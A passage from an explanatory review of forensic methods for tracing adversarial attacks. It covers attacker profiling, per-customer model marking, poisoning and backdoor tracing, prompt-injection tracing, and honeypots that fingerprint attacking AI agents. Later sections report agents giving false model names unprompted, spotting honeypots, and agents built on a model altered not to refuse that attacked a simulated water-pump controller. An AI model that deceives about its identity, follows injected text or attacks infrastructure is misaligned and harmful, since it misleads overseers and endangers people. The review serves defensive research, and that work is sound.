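Gong and colleagues also compared a PGD attack on AlexNet with the attacks in their collection. The closest match was a PGD attack on VGG19. They attribute this to the networks' similar design, since both have convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, with no shortcuts between layers. A nearest match can therefore suggest what an unfamiliar source model looks like, but an investigator who treated this one as an identification would have named VGG19 instead of AlexNet.

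The recovered regions are also only indirect evidence of what the attacker wanted. In a targeted PGD attack, the attacker chooses a label and the algorithm computes which pixels to change. The GradCAM map shows which regions contributed to the model's score for that label, and the attacker may never have thought about those regions. In an untargeted attack, the attacker doesn't choose the label either.

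A series of queries may reveal more about the attacker's objective than a single image. *AdvMind* (2020) presents a method, tested on black-box attacks, that infers the attacker's target label from the queries while the attack is still at an early stage. The method assumes that one attacker sends all the queries, so several people working together could defeat it. It also cannot help if the attacker prepared the input on a substitute model, because the operator then has no queries to examine. Even a correct inference identifies only the target label, and explaining why someone wanted a stop sign labelled as a speed limit requires evidence from outside the model.

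### Three attackers who send the same attack

Choi and colleagues take a more general approach. Instead of matching an attack to a list of known source models, they try to work out the attacker's knowledge, capability and objective from the attack itself. They begin with linear models, whose outputs are weighted sums of the input features. In their account, the attacker chooses the perturbation δ that maximises

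δᵀMᵀWMδ, subject to δᵀCδ ≤ c²

M contains the weights the attacker believes the target uses, so Mδ is the change the attacker expects in the outputs. W describes how much the attacker values a change in each output. C describes how much effort it takes to change each feature, and c is the limit on total effort. In an attacker profile, M is knowledge, W is the objective, and C and c are capability.

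Consider a target with two features and two outputs, where each output simply equals the corresponding feature. An investigator sees the perturbation (1, 0), which raises the first feature by 1 and leaves the second alone. Here are three attackers who could have sent it:

- Ana knows the model and can change both features equally easily, but values a change in the first output four times as much.
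- Ben knows the model and values both outputs equally, but pays four times as much to change the second feature.
- Cara values both outputs equally and can change both features equally easily, but wrongly believes that the model gives the first feature a weight of 2.

If the perturbation is (a₁, a₂), their calculations are as follows.

| Attacker | Gain | Limit | Best change to feature 1 alone | Best change to feature 2 alone |
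|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4a₁² + a₂² | a₁² + a₂² ≤ 1 | (1, 0), gain 4 | (0, 1), gain 1 |
| Ben | a₁² + a₂² | a₁² + 4a₂² ≤ 1 | (1, 0), gain 1 | (0, 0.5), gain 0.25 |
| Cara | (2a₁)² + a₂² | a₁² + a₂² ≤ 1 | (1, 0), gain 4 | (0, 1), gain 1 |

None of them gains by mixing the two changes. If Ana uses her whole budget, a₁² = 1 − a₂², so her gain is 4 − 3a₂², which is highest when a₂ is zero. The same is true of Cara. Ben's gain is 1 − 3a₂², which also peaks at zero. All three therefore choose (1, 0). They would gain just as much from (−1, 0), because only the size of the change matters.

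Seeing more attacks would not help the investigator. The best perturbation for a linear model does not depend on the input, so all three attackers would send (1, 0) every time. Ana and Cara are especially hard to separate because their gains are the same for every perturbation. In any attack on a linear model, the attacker's knowledge and objective affect the choice of perturbation only through the product MᵀWM, and many combinations of M and W give the same product.

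The attack rules out attackers who knew the model, valued both outputs equally and found the first feature harder to change, because they would have sent (0, 1).

### What the theorem proves

Choi and colleagues state the general result as a theorem with three parts. According to the theorem, for any attack on a linear model, if any two of the attacker's knowledge, capability and objective are fixed, there is always a value of the third that makes the attack optimal. The proof constructs that value in each case, under conditions that matter.

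All three parts require the attack to use the attacker's whole budget, because an attacker with budget left could have gained more by making the same change larger.

The first part of the theorem, which constructs an objective, also requires the matrix M to be invertible. The model must therefore have as many outputs as features, and no output can be a combination of the others. Many linear models fail this condition because they have one output and many features. Suppose a model has two features that are equally hard to change, and its only output equals the first feature. The best attack is then (1, 0), however much the attacker values the output. No objective could make (0, 1) the best attack, so the first part does not hold for this model.

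The proof of the second part constructs a capability by setting C equal to MᵀWM, which makes the attacker's cost identical to the gain. Every attack that uses the whole budget then produces the same gain. For someone with Ben's knowledge and objective, (1, 0) would be no better than (0, 1) or (0.6, 0.8). The observed attack is optimal only because it ties with all the others, so this attacker would have had no particular reason to choose it.

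Adding an extra cost to the construction for every change except those along the direction of the observed attack removes the ties. Ben's costs have this form, since a₁² + 4a₂² is his gain, a₁² + a₂², plus an extra 3a₂². This works for any attack that affects the model as the attacker understands it, even if the model has only one output.

The third part, which constructs the attacker's knowledge, does hold for models with one output. If the attacker believes that the weights are Cδ, where δ is the observed perturbation, then δ and −δ are the only optimal attacks. So whatever the attacker's capabilities and goals, some mistaken belief about the model would explain the attack.

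The theorem is therefore slightly too broad as stated, but its main conclusion, that an attack on a linear model does not identify a unique attacker, still holds.

### Reproducing the attack without finding the attacker

Choi and colleagues propose SHERLOC, a method that searches for an attacker whose best attacks are closest to the observed ones. For each candidate attacker, SHERLOC computes the best attack on every original input and measures how far that attack is from the observed one. It then adjusts the candidate to reduce the total distance.

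The researchers score the result in two ways. The reconstruction score measures how well the inferred attacker reproduces the attacks, and the recovery score measures how close its knowledge, capability or objective is to the truth. For both, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the starting guess. A negative recovery score means the estimate is further from the truth than the starting guess.

On artificial data, the reconstruction scores were at least 0.95 in every reported case. The recovery scores varied much more. The polynomial models in the table use squares and products of features as well as the features themselves.

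| Features | Capability, linear | Capability, polynomial | Objective, linear | Objective, polynomial | Knowledge, linear | Knowledge, polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.02–0.34 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.20 | – |
| 8 | 0.17 | – | 0.20 | – | 0.02 | – |
| 12 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.46–0.50 |
| 16 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.64–0.72 |

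For linear models, recovery of the attacker's capability fell from 1.00 with two features to 0.07 with 16. These figures come from a version called SHERLOC+, which was given part of the answer in advance. Its input included how widely the attacker's difficulty in changing the data varied across directions, but it had to infer which directions were easy and which were hard.

The number of angles needed to describe those directions helps explain the fall. It is d(d − 1)/2 for d features, so two features need one angle and 16 need 120. An attack on 16 features provides only 16 numbers, and attacks on other inputs provide the same ones. Choi and colleagues conclude more broadly that the set of possible attackers grows with the number of features. Their results for capability fit this, but recovery of the objective rose from 0.15 to 0.30 between four and 16 features, and recovery of knowledge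 was higher with 16 features than with two.

Polynomial models gave much better results because the best attack on them depends on the input. The most influential feature may differ between inputs, so an investigator can compare attacks on different inputs to learn how easily the attacker can change each feature. Recovery of the attacker's capability and objective was close to perfect at every size tested.

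The attacker's knowledge remained difficult to recover. With 12 features, its recovery score was 0.46 to 0.48 after 100 attacks and 0.49 to 0.50 after 1,000, and it did not improve further after 5,000. One likely reason is that different beliefs can lead to the same choices. An attacker who thinks every weight in the model is twice its real value will choose the same attack as one who knows the real weights, so no number of attacks would reveal the mistake.

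The results on artificial data were favourable. For each setting, the researchers reported the best version of SHERLOC among those that reproduced the attacks well. On real breast cancer data, the linear version reproduced the attacks perfectly, but its recovery score for capability was −11.7. Polynomial models also did poorly there, scoring −4.4. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the polynomial version scored 0.87 to 0.95 for the objective but only 0.19 to 0.49 for capability.

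These results are consistent with the success of Yao and colleagues in identifying source models. Both concern what the attacker knew, but the tasks are very different. Choosing one of 135 known networks requires only that their traces differ, while SHERLOC has to estimate the weights of an unseen model.

### Why the wrong attacker can still improve a defence

Choi and colleagues also used the inferred attackers to train defences. They added a penalty to the model's training for the damage that the inferred attacker's best attacks would do. They then compared the improvement with what the defender would have achieved by knowing the real attacker:

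gain = (D(inferred) − D(baseline)) / (D(true) − D(baseline))

Here D is the effectiveness of the defence, and the baseline is a defence based on what the defender assumed before seeing any attacks. In the trials on inferring the attacker's knowledge, the gain ranged from 0.89 to 1.00. For linear models on the digits data, the recovery score was close to zero, yet the defence achieved 95% to 97% of the possible improvement.

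The example of Ana, Ben and Cara shows why. All three produce the same perturbation, (1, 0), so training a model against any of them has the same effect. If the defender infers Ana when the real attacker is Ben, the training is no worse. The defence depends on what the attacker does, and SHERLOC can reproduce that behaviour well even when it infers the wrong reasons for it.

The percentages are shares of a small benefit. On the digits data, knowing the real attacker raised the linear model's average probability for the correct answer by 0.065, so using the inferred attacker raised it by about 0.06. The researchers left out settings where knowing the real attacker made no measurable difference. They could not draw conclusions about capability, where the possible improvement was generally below 0.02.

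For the objective, the gain ranged from 0.72 to 1.05. A version of SHERLOC that was given the same background information but no attacks gained 0.15 to 0.20. This is good evidence that most of the gain came from the attacks rather than the background information.

A wrong profile matters more once the situation changes. Suppose the defender retrains the model so that the first output is only a quarter of the first feature. Ana and Ben learn about the change, but Cara does not. Ana now does best with (0, 1) and Ben with (0, 0.5), while Cara keeps sending (1, 0). A defender who had prepared for the wrong attacker would now expect the wrong attack. But the defender could also learn more from the new attack, because the three attackers no longer behave identically.

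### What SHERLOC needs to know

SHERLOC requires the original input behind every attack. An operator may have that input if the attacker altered an existing record. If the investigator has to estimate it, any error in the estimate becomes part of the perturbation that SHERLOC analyzes.

The defender must also assume a general form for the attacker's calculation, such as the weighted gain and cost limit in the linear case. An attacker who only wants to cross a decision boundary, or who stops at the first change that works, would not fit that form. SHERLOC might still find a profile that reproduces such attacks, but the costs and aims in that profile could be meaningless.

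All the experiments used linear, logistic or polynomial models with at most a few dozen features. Choi and colleagues chose them partly because simple models are easier to interpret and check, so people often prefer them where safety matters. An image classifier may have tens of thousands of input values and millions of weights. Attacks on it vary with the input, as they do for polynomial models, and that variation might help an investigator. But the investigator would have far more to estimate, and each candidate attacker would take much longer to test.

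## Can an attack be traced to a customer or a point of entry?

An investigator can learn more from an attack if the defender has prepared for one. A company that sells a model can mark each customer's copy, so that an attack computed on one copy contains traces of that copy's mark. A company that stores its training data can search it for the examples that corrupted a model, and if it also stores the documents its language model reads, it can search them for the passage that contained the attack. These methods lead to a customer account, a data file or a document. Knowing who owns it brings the investigator closer to a culprit than knowing only the attack method, but someone else may have used the account or tampered with the file or document.

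### Marking each customer's copy

Suppose a company installs the same road-sign classifier in many customers' cars. Customers have only black-box access, so one who wants to attack the classifier has to query their own copy until they find a sticker that makes it misread a stop sign. They then put the sticker on a real sign to fool other cars. The investigators have the sticker and want to know which customer's copy was used to develop it.

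*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) proposed giving each customer a slightly different copy of a model, mainly so that an attack developed on one copy would fail on the others. It also suggested that the seller could trace an attack to the copy it was developed on, and that this might deter customers from attacking.

In *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example*, Cheng and Min (2022) give each copy its own random mask, a fixed set of pixels that the copy sets to zero before it processes an image. Changing a masked pixel has no effect on that copy's answer, so the perturbation should be unusually small at the pixels masked in the attacker's copy. Cheng, Min and colleagues (2023) published a fuller version under the same title.

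All copies share the later layers of one base model, so for each customer the seller needs to retrain only the first few layers on images with that customer's mask.

Hu, Cheng and Dou (2024), in *Identification of Collusive Adversaries from a Single Adversarial Example*, a student project supervised by Minhao Cheng, explain how to trace an attack when the original image is available. The investigator subtracts the original to get the perturbation δ and gives each copy j an "innocence score":

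sⱼ = the average of |δ| over the pixels that copy j masks

The copy with the lowest score is the likely source. Here is an invented example with three customers and an image of four pixels.

| Pixel | Copies that mask it | Size of change, A alone | Size of change, A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C | 0.01 | 0.040 |
| 2 | A, B | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| 3 | B, C | 0.08 | 0.045 |
| 4 | None | 0.09 | 0.075 |

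When A attacks alone, A's score is (0.01 + 0.02)/2 = 0.015, while B's is 0.050 and C's is 0.045, so the investigator correctly picks A.

With ten copies, Hu and colleagues correctly traced a single attacker 91.0% to 97.4% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. They counted only attacks that also fooled at least one other copy. Cheng and colleagues also developed a version that works without the original image. The published code for *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example* demonstrates both versions with 50 copies.

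The masks make the model less accurate because they hide part of every image. Hu and colleagues masked about half of the pixel values, and average accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.9% to 89.7% for ResNet18 and from 91.0% to 80.9% for VGG16. They describe performance as largely intact in most cases, but the VGG16 copies made about twice as many mistakes as the original model, which few sellers would accept.

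### Adding a tracer to each copy

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, leave the images alone and add a second network, called a tracer, to each copy. The copy for customer i computes

Mᵢ(x) = C(x) + α Tᵢ(x)

C is the main classifier, which is the same for everyone. Tᵢ is the customer's tracer, and α controls how much the tracer counts. C and Tᵢ each give one number per label, and the copy chooses the label with the highest total.

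The seller first trains one tracer to be fragile, so that a little noise in the image changes its output a lot. Each customer then gets this tracer with its outputs in a different order. An output that supports "stop" in one copy might support "yield" in another.

An attacker looking for a small change that alters the copy's answer will find the tracer's output easier to shift than the main classifier's. The perturbation therefore tends to push the attacker's own tracer towards the wrong label. It usually does not push the other tracers towards that label, because their outputs are in a different order.

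To trace an attack, the investigator runs the altered image x′ through every copy. In each one, the label with the highest total is probably the attacker's, and the runner-up is probably the correct one. The investigator then computes how strongly the tracer prefers the first to the second:

Tᵢ(x′)[attacker's label] − Tᵢ(x′)[correct label]

Suppose the sticker makes cars read "stop" as "yield". Customer 1's tracer gives "yield" 0.9 and "stop" −0.8, a difference of 1.7. Customer 2's tracer gives "yield" 0.1 and "stop" 0.0, a difference of 0.1. Customer 1's copy is then the more likely source.

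Fang and colleagues tested five copies against four black-box attacks, using two network designs on each of three image datasets.

| Tracer weight α | Tracing accuracy | Largest loss of model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 70.0–97.3% | 0.08 percentage points |
| 0.10 | 87.8–97.4% | 0.25 percentage points |
| 0.15 | 90.2–98.0% | 0.75 percentage points |

The tracers reduced the model's accuracy much less than the masks did. They also need to be fragile, as the design assumes. In one test, using a tracer that reacted only weakly to noise reduced tracing accuracy from 98.0% to 31.8%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing.

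However, many of the attacks in these tests fooled only the copy they came from, which makes them easy to trace and harmless to other customers. With α at 0.15 and an attack method called HSJA, 892 of 1,000 attacks fooled only their own copy, and the researchers counted all of them as correctly traced. Of the 108 that fooled another copy, they traced 81, or 75%. An investigator called in by a victim would see only attacks like these 108, so 75% is a better guide than the overall figure of 97.3%. With another method, QEBA, the researchers traced 94% of the attacks that fooled another copy.

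Some attacks work on other copies partly because the tracer has limited influence. Its outputs lie between −1 and 1, so with α at 0.15 it can change the gap between two labels by at most 0.3. If the main classifier scores the correct label higher than the others by more than that, the attacker has to change the main classifier's scores too, and every customer has the same main classifier.

The number of copies is also limited. To keep the tracers distinct, Fang and colleagues allow any two orderings to agree on at most one label. With K labels, this permits at most K(K − 1) copies, which is 90 for ten labels and 9,900 for 100. They suggest scrambling the tracer's input to make more. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, they estimate that tracing accuracy stays above 96% with ten copies. That estimate may not hold for a seller with thousands of customers, because each additional copy is another chance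 for an innocent customer to get the highest score.

### Customers who pool their copies

Several customers can work together, or one attacker can open several accounts. *Adaptive Attractors* (2023) calls this a collusion attack and describes how an attacker could combine information from several copies to weaken the effect of their differences.

In the example with three customers, suppose A and B each compute a perturbation and average the two. Only pixel 2, which both copies mask, still has a very small change. Scoring the customers one at a time gives 0.028 for A, 0.030 for B and 0.043 for C, so the investigator would accuse A and miss B. Hu and colleagues instead score each pair of customers on the pixels that both of their copies mask. The scores are 0.015 for A and B, 0.040 for A and C, and 0.045 for B and C, so the investigator would correctly identify A and B.

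With ten customers there are 45 possible pairs, so a random guess would be right about 2% of the time. Hu and colleagues identified both attackers in 56% to 85% of cases, depending on the model, the images and the attack method. They did better against SimBA, an attack that tries one change at a time, than against NES, which estimates the gradient from random noise. The noise probably leaves small changes even at masked pixels, which don't affect the model's answer.

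Accuracy improved when the investigator had several images from the same attackers, but fell when a third attacker joined. If each copy masks half the pixel values at random, two copies have about a quarter of all pixel values masked in common, and three have about an eighth. A third attacker therefore leaves the investigator with less evidence to average.

This method requires the investigator to know how many customers took part. Suppose A acted alone but the investigator assumes two attackers. Any pixels that A's mask shares with another copy's mask will have small changes, so every pair that includes A will look guilty. The investigator will then accuse A and an innocent customer.

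Fang and colleagues found that pooling also weakens their tracers. When an attacker used two copies, tracing accuracy fell from 98.0% to 50.0%. They raised it to 97.5% by also giving each copy a different main classifier, trained so that its gradients point in a different direction from the others'. This requires the seller to train a separate main classifier for every customer. The improvement may come partly from attacks no longer working on other copies. That protects other customers, but it is weaker evidence of how well the seller could trace an attack that did succeed.

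### From a copy to a customer

A correct trace identifies a copy of the model, and the seller's records show which account received it. The attacker may be someone else who stole the copy, shared the account or borrowed a car that runs the model. Establishing who used the copy requires evidence from outside the model.

If customers query the model through the seller's servers, the seller can also check the trace against the query log. There may be no such log if the model runs inside a customer's car.

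Both methods always attribute the attack to a customer, even if the attacker computed it on an unrelated substitute model instead of one of the copies. A threshold for rejecting weak matches could help, as it could with unlisted attack methods, but the seller would have to test it on attacks computed on models other than the copies.

These marks also depend on the attacker having only black-box access. An attacker with the model's weights could remove the tracer and attack the main classifier directly, so the marks are of little use for models that anyone can download.

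### Tracing a corrupted model to its training data

Attackers can also corrupt a model before anyone uses it. In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model later makes a mistake the attacker wants. For example, the planted examples may teach a model to read any stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the sticker is its trigger.

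*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) starts from a single mistake that a model made during an attack and searches for the training examples that caused it. The method needs the input, the wrong answer, the model and all of its training data.

Checking every possible set of training examples is impossible because the number of sets grows exponentially with the size of the data. Scoring examples one at a time works poorly because poisoning usually depends on many examples acting together. Shan and colleagues tried influence functions, a standard way to estimate how much one example contributed to a model's answer. On a simple backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model, precision and recall were both below 69%. On a model trained on the larger ImageNet dataset, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

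Their own method works on groups:

1. Cluster the training examples by how they affect the model's parameters.
2. Use unlearning, which approximates how the model would behave if it had never seen a given cluster, to find clusters that did not contribute to the mistake.
3. Discard those clusters and repeat the process on the remaining examples.

Suppose a model trained on 10,000 images misclassifies stop signs with stickers as speed limit signs. If unlearning a cluster of 6,000 images doesn't weaken this error, those images are probably clean, and the investigator continues with the other 4,000. The search ends when only images that contribute to the error remain. The clustering has to keep the poisoned images together. If it split them into two groups, each large enough to cause the error alone, unlearning one group might make little difference, and the investigator could wrongly rule out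 poisoned images.

Shan and colleagues tested the method on six kinds of poisoning attack, in image recognition and malware detection. In three of them, the attacker could give the planted examples false labels, while in the rest the labels had to stay correct. Across all six, more than 98.4% of the examples the method flagged really were poisoned (its precision), and it found more than 96.8% of the poisoned examples (its recall). At those rates, an investigator with 1,000 poisoned examples would find about 968 and wrongly flag about 16 clean ones.

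The result is a list of training examples. If the company recorded where each one came from, the list may point to a data supplier or to a weak point in the company's own systems. Shan and colleagues stress precision because a false match could lead to a false accusation. In the case above, 16 innocent examples scattered among several suppliers would not matter much if one supplier had provided most of the other 968, but an investigator who relied on a single match could accuse the wrong supplier.

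Even a supplier that provided all the poisoned data may be innocent. Training data often passes through several collectors, labellers and brokers, and an attacker could have broken into any of their systems. The attacker could also have broken into the company's own server after the company checked the data and before training began.

The method cannot work if the company has deleted its training data. Without records of where the data came from, the investigator can identify the poisoned examples but not their source. Shan and colleagues assume that the attacker poisoned no more than half of the data and did not interfere with any other part of the training. If several attackers poisoned the same model independently, the investigator finds only the data that caused the mistake under investigation.

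In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on data they keep to themselves, so the organiser has no central dataset to search. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for tracing a model's mistake to the participants who caused it. The method identifies an account or device instead of a file, but someone other than the participant may control the device.

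### Tracing a language model's answer to injected text

A language model often answers from material written by strangers, such as web pages, emails or documents from a database. An attacker can put instructions for the model in this material, which is called prompt injection, or plant a false statement for the model to repeat. The newspaper Nikkei found that researchers from 14 universities had used white or tiny text in their papers to hide instructions for AI reviewers to give positive reviews.

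To trace a suspicious answer to its source, an investigator can remove the passages the model was given one at a time and see whether the model becomes less likely to give that answer. But if an attacker planted the same false statement in two passages, removing either one leaves the other in place, so the likelihood barely changes and neither passage looks responsible. Testing every combination would solve this, but 50 passages have 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a quadrillion. The investigator could also ask the model which passages it used, but the injected text may include an instruction to cite the wrong ones.

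*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's attention weights instead. As a language model produces each token (a word or part of a word) of its answer, it gives every earlier token a weight, which determines how much that token affects the calculation. The investigator can therefore score a passage by the weight the model gave the passage's tokens while producing the answer.

Averaging over all the tokens in a passage does not work well, because most of them carry little information even in a passage that matters. AttnTrace averages only the K tokens with the most weight:

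score = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_K) / K

where a₁ to a_K are the K largest average weights in the passage. Suppose an injected passage has ten tokens, two with weights of 0.09 and 0.07 and eight with 0.005. Its ordinary average is 0.020. A harmless passage whose ten tokens all have a weight of 0.025 would rank above it. With K = 2, the injected passage scores 0.080 and the harmless one 0.025.

Two injected passages with the same aim can also divide the model's attention, so each scores lower than it would alone. AttnTrace therefore repeats the calculation on random selections of passages and averages the scores. Some selections contain only one of the two, so the other doesn't lower its score.

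On HotpotQA, a collection of questions, AttnTrace found injected instructions with precision and recall of 0.95. An earlier method, TracLLM, which removes passages and observes the effect, achieved 0.80 for both. AttnTrace took about 10 seconds per case and TracLLM more than 100. Wang and colleagues also report that AttnTrace worked against 15 kinds of attack and one they designed to defeat it. Outside specialists may still find ways to break it, as with defences against adversarial images.

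Wang and colleagues describe two more specialised methods. PromptLocate finds injected instructions but is not suited to finding planted false statements. RAGOrigin works only for systems that retrieve documents from a database.

Injected text has to be detected before it can be traced, as *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out, and the same is true of altered images. If a detector raises a false alarm, AttnTrace will still rank the passages, and the top one may simply contain the correct answer.

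The choice of detector therefore matters. Zou and colleagues found that their own detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean prompts on average, while another, DataSentinel, flagged 33.6%, including every clean prompt in two sets of long documents. If 10 prompts in 1,000 contained injected text, the first detector would raise about 5 false alarms and the second about 333. For long documents, Wang and colleagues suggest reversing the order, first using AttnTrace to pick the most influential passages and then running a detector on only those.

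An investigator may also lack access to a commercial model's attention weights. Wang and colleagues suggest using an open model, such as Llama-3.1-8B, instead. This shows which passages influence the substitute, but the commercial model may have responded to different ones.

A successful trace leads to a passage in a document, but the document's named author may not have written that passage. One co-author may have hidden an instruction in a paper without telling the others, or an intruder may have edited a web page through a stolen account. In a workplace chat, the trace might lead to a message that someone else sent from an employee's account. The platform's edit history and login records may show which account added the text and from where, if the operator kept them.

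## What can be learned when the attacker is an AI agent?

A language model can carry out an attack as well as be the target of one. In an AI agent, the model chooses an action, such as running a command or requesting a web page. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next action. Attackers have begun to use agents to break into computer systems, so investigators now also ask which model and harness the attacker used.

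What investigators can learn about an AI agent describes a tool, as the name of an attack method does. But these agents usually send ordinary requests and commands rather than computing a perturbation, so investigators look for patterns in what they write and how they behave.

### What the defender sees

When an agent attacks a company's server, the company can record the requests that reach the server and, if the agent gets in, the commands it runs there. The company can't see the attacker's instructions, the model's reasoning or anything that happens on the attacker's machine. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) calls this setting "blind and passive", because the defender sees only the effects of the agent's actions and can't question the model.

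These records may still contain clues to which model the agent uses. When an agent makes something up, such as a password to try or a reason for a request, the result depends partly on how the model was trained. Chance also makes runs of the same model differ, so investigators need features that stay the same from run to run.

Conversations contain many such features. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, held ordinary conversations with agents built on six known models. A classifier that used punctuation, word choice and short sequences of letters identified the model from a few turns 98% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing. The victim of an intrusion usually has much less text.

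Agents also differ in how they use a website. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test site where people and seven browsing agents booked flights, shopped and posted on a forum. The agents' typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished them from people and from one another, but the technical details of the browser helped little when several agents shared them. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) used a browsing agent's actions and their timing to identify which of 14 models was behind it. Both studies used harmless tasks, and an agent that breaks into a server through its command line may produce no mouse movements to analyze.

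### Decoys that make agents reveal themselves

Some requests say very little about the agent that sent them. Pasquini and colleagues measure how informative a point of contact g is, such as a login form, by

δ(g) = the average of TV(g(A), g(A′)) over all pairs of different attackers A and A′

Here the attackers differ in their model or harness, and g(A) gives the probability of each input A might enter. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities.

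Suppose one model tries the username "admin" 70% of the time and "root" 30%, while another tries them 60% and 40% of the time. The total variation distance between the models is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. An investigator who sees one login attempt, and considers the two models equally likely beforehand, can name the right one at most 55% of the time. If the first model always tried "admin" and the second always tried "root", the distance would be 1 and a single attempt would identify the model.

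A honeypot is a decoy system meant to attract attackers. Pasquini and colleagues design theirs to bring δ as close to 1 as possible by making the agent do something informative before it can get what it is looking for. They call these decoys shibboleth traps, after the biblical story in which people's pronunciation of a word revealed where they came from.

One trap imitates a server that holds access keys for electrical substations, but the keys are fake. To open a session, the agent has to state which model it uses. To get the keys, it has to write a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the planned change. The defender then has the model name the agent gave and three samples of the model's writing.

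Unlike a prompt injection, the trap contains no instruction that diverts the agent from its task. When the researchers tested both approaches on five models, the trap obtained the model's true name in 14 of 15 runs, while an injection that asked for the same information obtained it in none of 30. The agents recognised the injection as an attempt to manipulate them, and some then concluded that the server was a honeypot.

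### Declared names and writing style

Agents sometimes give false names even when nobody has told them to lie. In 32% of runs, the agent gave at least one false name, usually that of a retired model or a placeholder. One agent running Grok 4.6 used 69 different names in 123 attempts and gave its true name only once. The researchers therefore ignore a list of common false names and accept the first valid name that remains. This rule identified the right model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for accepting the first name given.

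If the agent gives no valid name, the system compares its writing with that of known models. It counts sequences of two to five characters in the agent's texts, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and averages the results into a list of numbers, f. Each known model m has a template Tₘ, made in the same way from a few of its attacks. The classifier chooses the model with the highest value of

cos(f − μ, Tₘ − μ)

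where μ is the average list for all the known attacks. Subtracting μ reduces the influence of what the models have in common, such as the vocabulary of log entries. The cosine is 1 if the two remaining lists point in exactly the same direction.

Pasquini and colleagues tested 15 models on seven tasks, including finding vulnerabilities, stealing passwords and copying sensitive data. Random guessing would have been right about 7% of the time. These are the results for the substation server and for a second trap imitating a desk that approves technical changes. In the last two columns, the style classifier had no training examples from the task or harness it was tested on.

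| Trap | Evidence | Familiar task and harness | New task | New harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substation server | Declared name | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Substation server | Writing style | 45% | 36% | 41% |
| Substation server | Both | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| Change desk | Declared name | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Change desk | Writing style | 54% | 54% | 51% |
| Change desk | Both | 92% | 92% | 92% |

The combined accuracy of 90% to 92% comes mostly from agents naming themselves. Writing style adds only two or three percentage points, because the system uses it only when there is no valid name. An attacker can tell the agent to give a false name, in which case the defender has to rely on style.

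The classifier that used style alone identified the right model 36% to 54% of the time. If its errors are spread evenly over the other 14 models, a match has a likelihood ratio of roughly 8 to 16. This is too weak to identify a model with confidence, but it can narrow the search. The right model was among the classifier's top three candidates in 54% to 78% of cases. Some models were much easier to recognise than others. Over the traps that collected writing, the classifier identified Grok 4.6 in 81% of runs and GLM-5.3 in only 21%.

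The style classifier always chooses the nearest known model, so it will mislabel an unfamiliar model as a similar one. Pasquini and colleagues can add a new model without retraining the classifier, but they first need a few attacks known to have come from it. A declared name can identify a new model without these samples. In a small trial on the internet, the traps recorded real attacks, and in one case the system identified DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness, neither of which was in the original test. However, the researchers can't easily check an identification in a real attack because they don't know which agent was actually used.

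### Recognising the harness

The harness has little effect on an agent's wording, but it affects what happens to the agent's commands and their results. Some harnesses mask passwords and keys before the model can read them. A defender can therefore leak a credential through a decoy and watch for the agent to use it. If the agent tries to log in with a shortened copy, its harness probably masked the original, and the way it was shortened may indicate which harness it was.

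The trap for identifying harnesses combines this test with others, such as leaving a request unanswered for 150 seconds to find out when the harness stops waiting. Before the experiment, Pasquini and colleagues used the source code of about twenty harnesses to write the rules for interpreting the results. They then tested three popular general-purpose harnesses (Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode) and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

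The rules identified the right harness in 92% of runs. In 44% of runs, the evidence fitted only one harness, and the rules were right in all of these. Most of the other correct answers relied on weaker evidence, such as several requests arriving at once, which the model rather than the harness could have caused. Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, which no other harness used, so the model's behavior may have contributed to Claude Code's score of 96%.

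### What commands and habits reveal

Trace, a system by Ediga and Chattopadhyay (2026), identifies an agent's model family from the shell commands the agent runs after it gets into a honeypot. Pasquini and colleagues report that it is correct in 98% of sessions. This is far better than the results for writing style, but the test was easier. It used a closed set of seven models, each from a different family, and a single hacking exercise. *Say Shibboleth* used 15 models, including close relatives such as two versions of DeepSeek-V4, and its classifier had to identify the exact version.

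The two results therefore don't show whether commands are better evidence than prose. A fair comparison would use the same models and tasks for both. Commands have one practical disadvantage, since the defender gets them only if the agent manages to run something on the honeypot.

Dell'Omo and Voltani (2026), in *Stinging the Swarm*, tried to learn about the attacker behind a large group of agents. They had 2,400 agents attack a simulated controller for a water pump. When a filter in front of the controller classified an agent as hostile, it diverted that agent to a decoy copy of the controller, which accepted and recorded the agent's commands. All the agents used the same model, a version of Llama 3.3 altered not to refuse harmful requests.

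The researchers divided the agents into four groups of 600. They gave one group no instructions about secrecy, told another not to reveal its instructions or objective, and warned a third that the network contained honeypots. They gave the last group a cover story in which each agent was a maintenance technician.

In the records, every agent read from the controller before writing to it. About nine in ten of the values the agents wrote were 65,535, the largest number that fits in 16 bits, and they mainly targeted the two settings that control the pump's speed. In forms they filled in, the agents also named a common Python library for communicating with industrial equipment.

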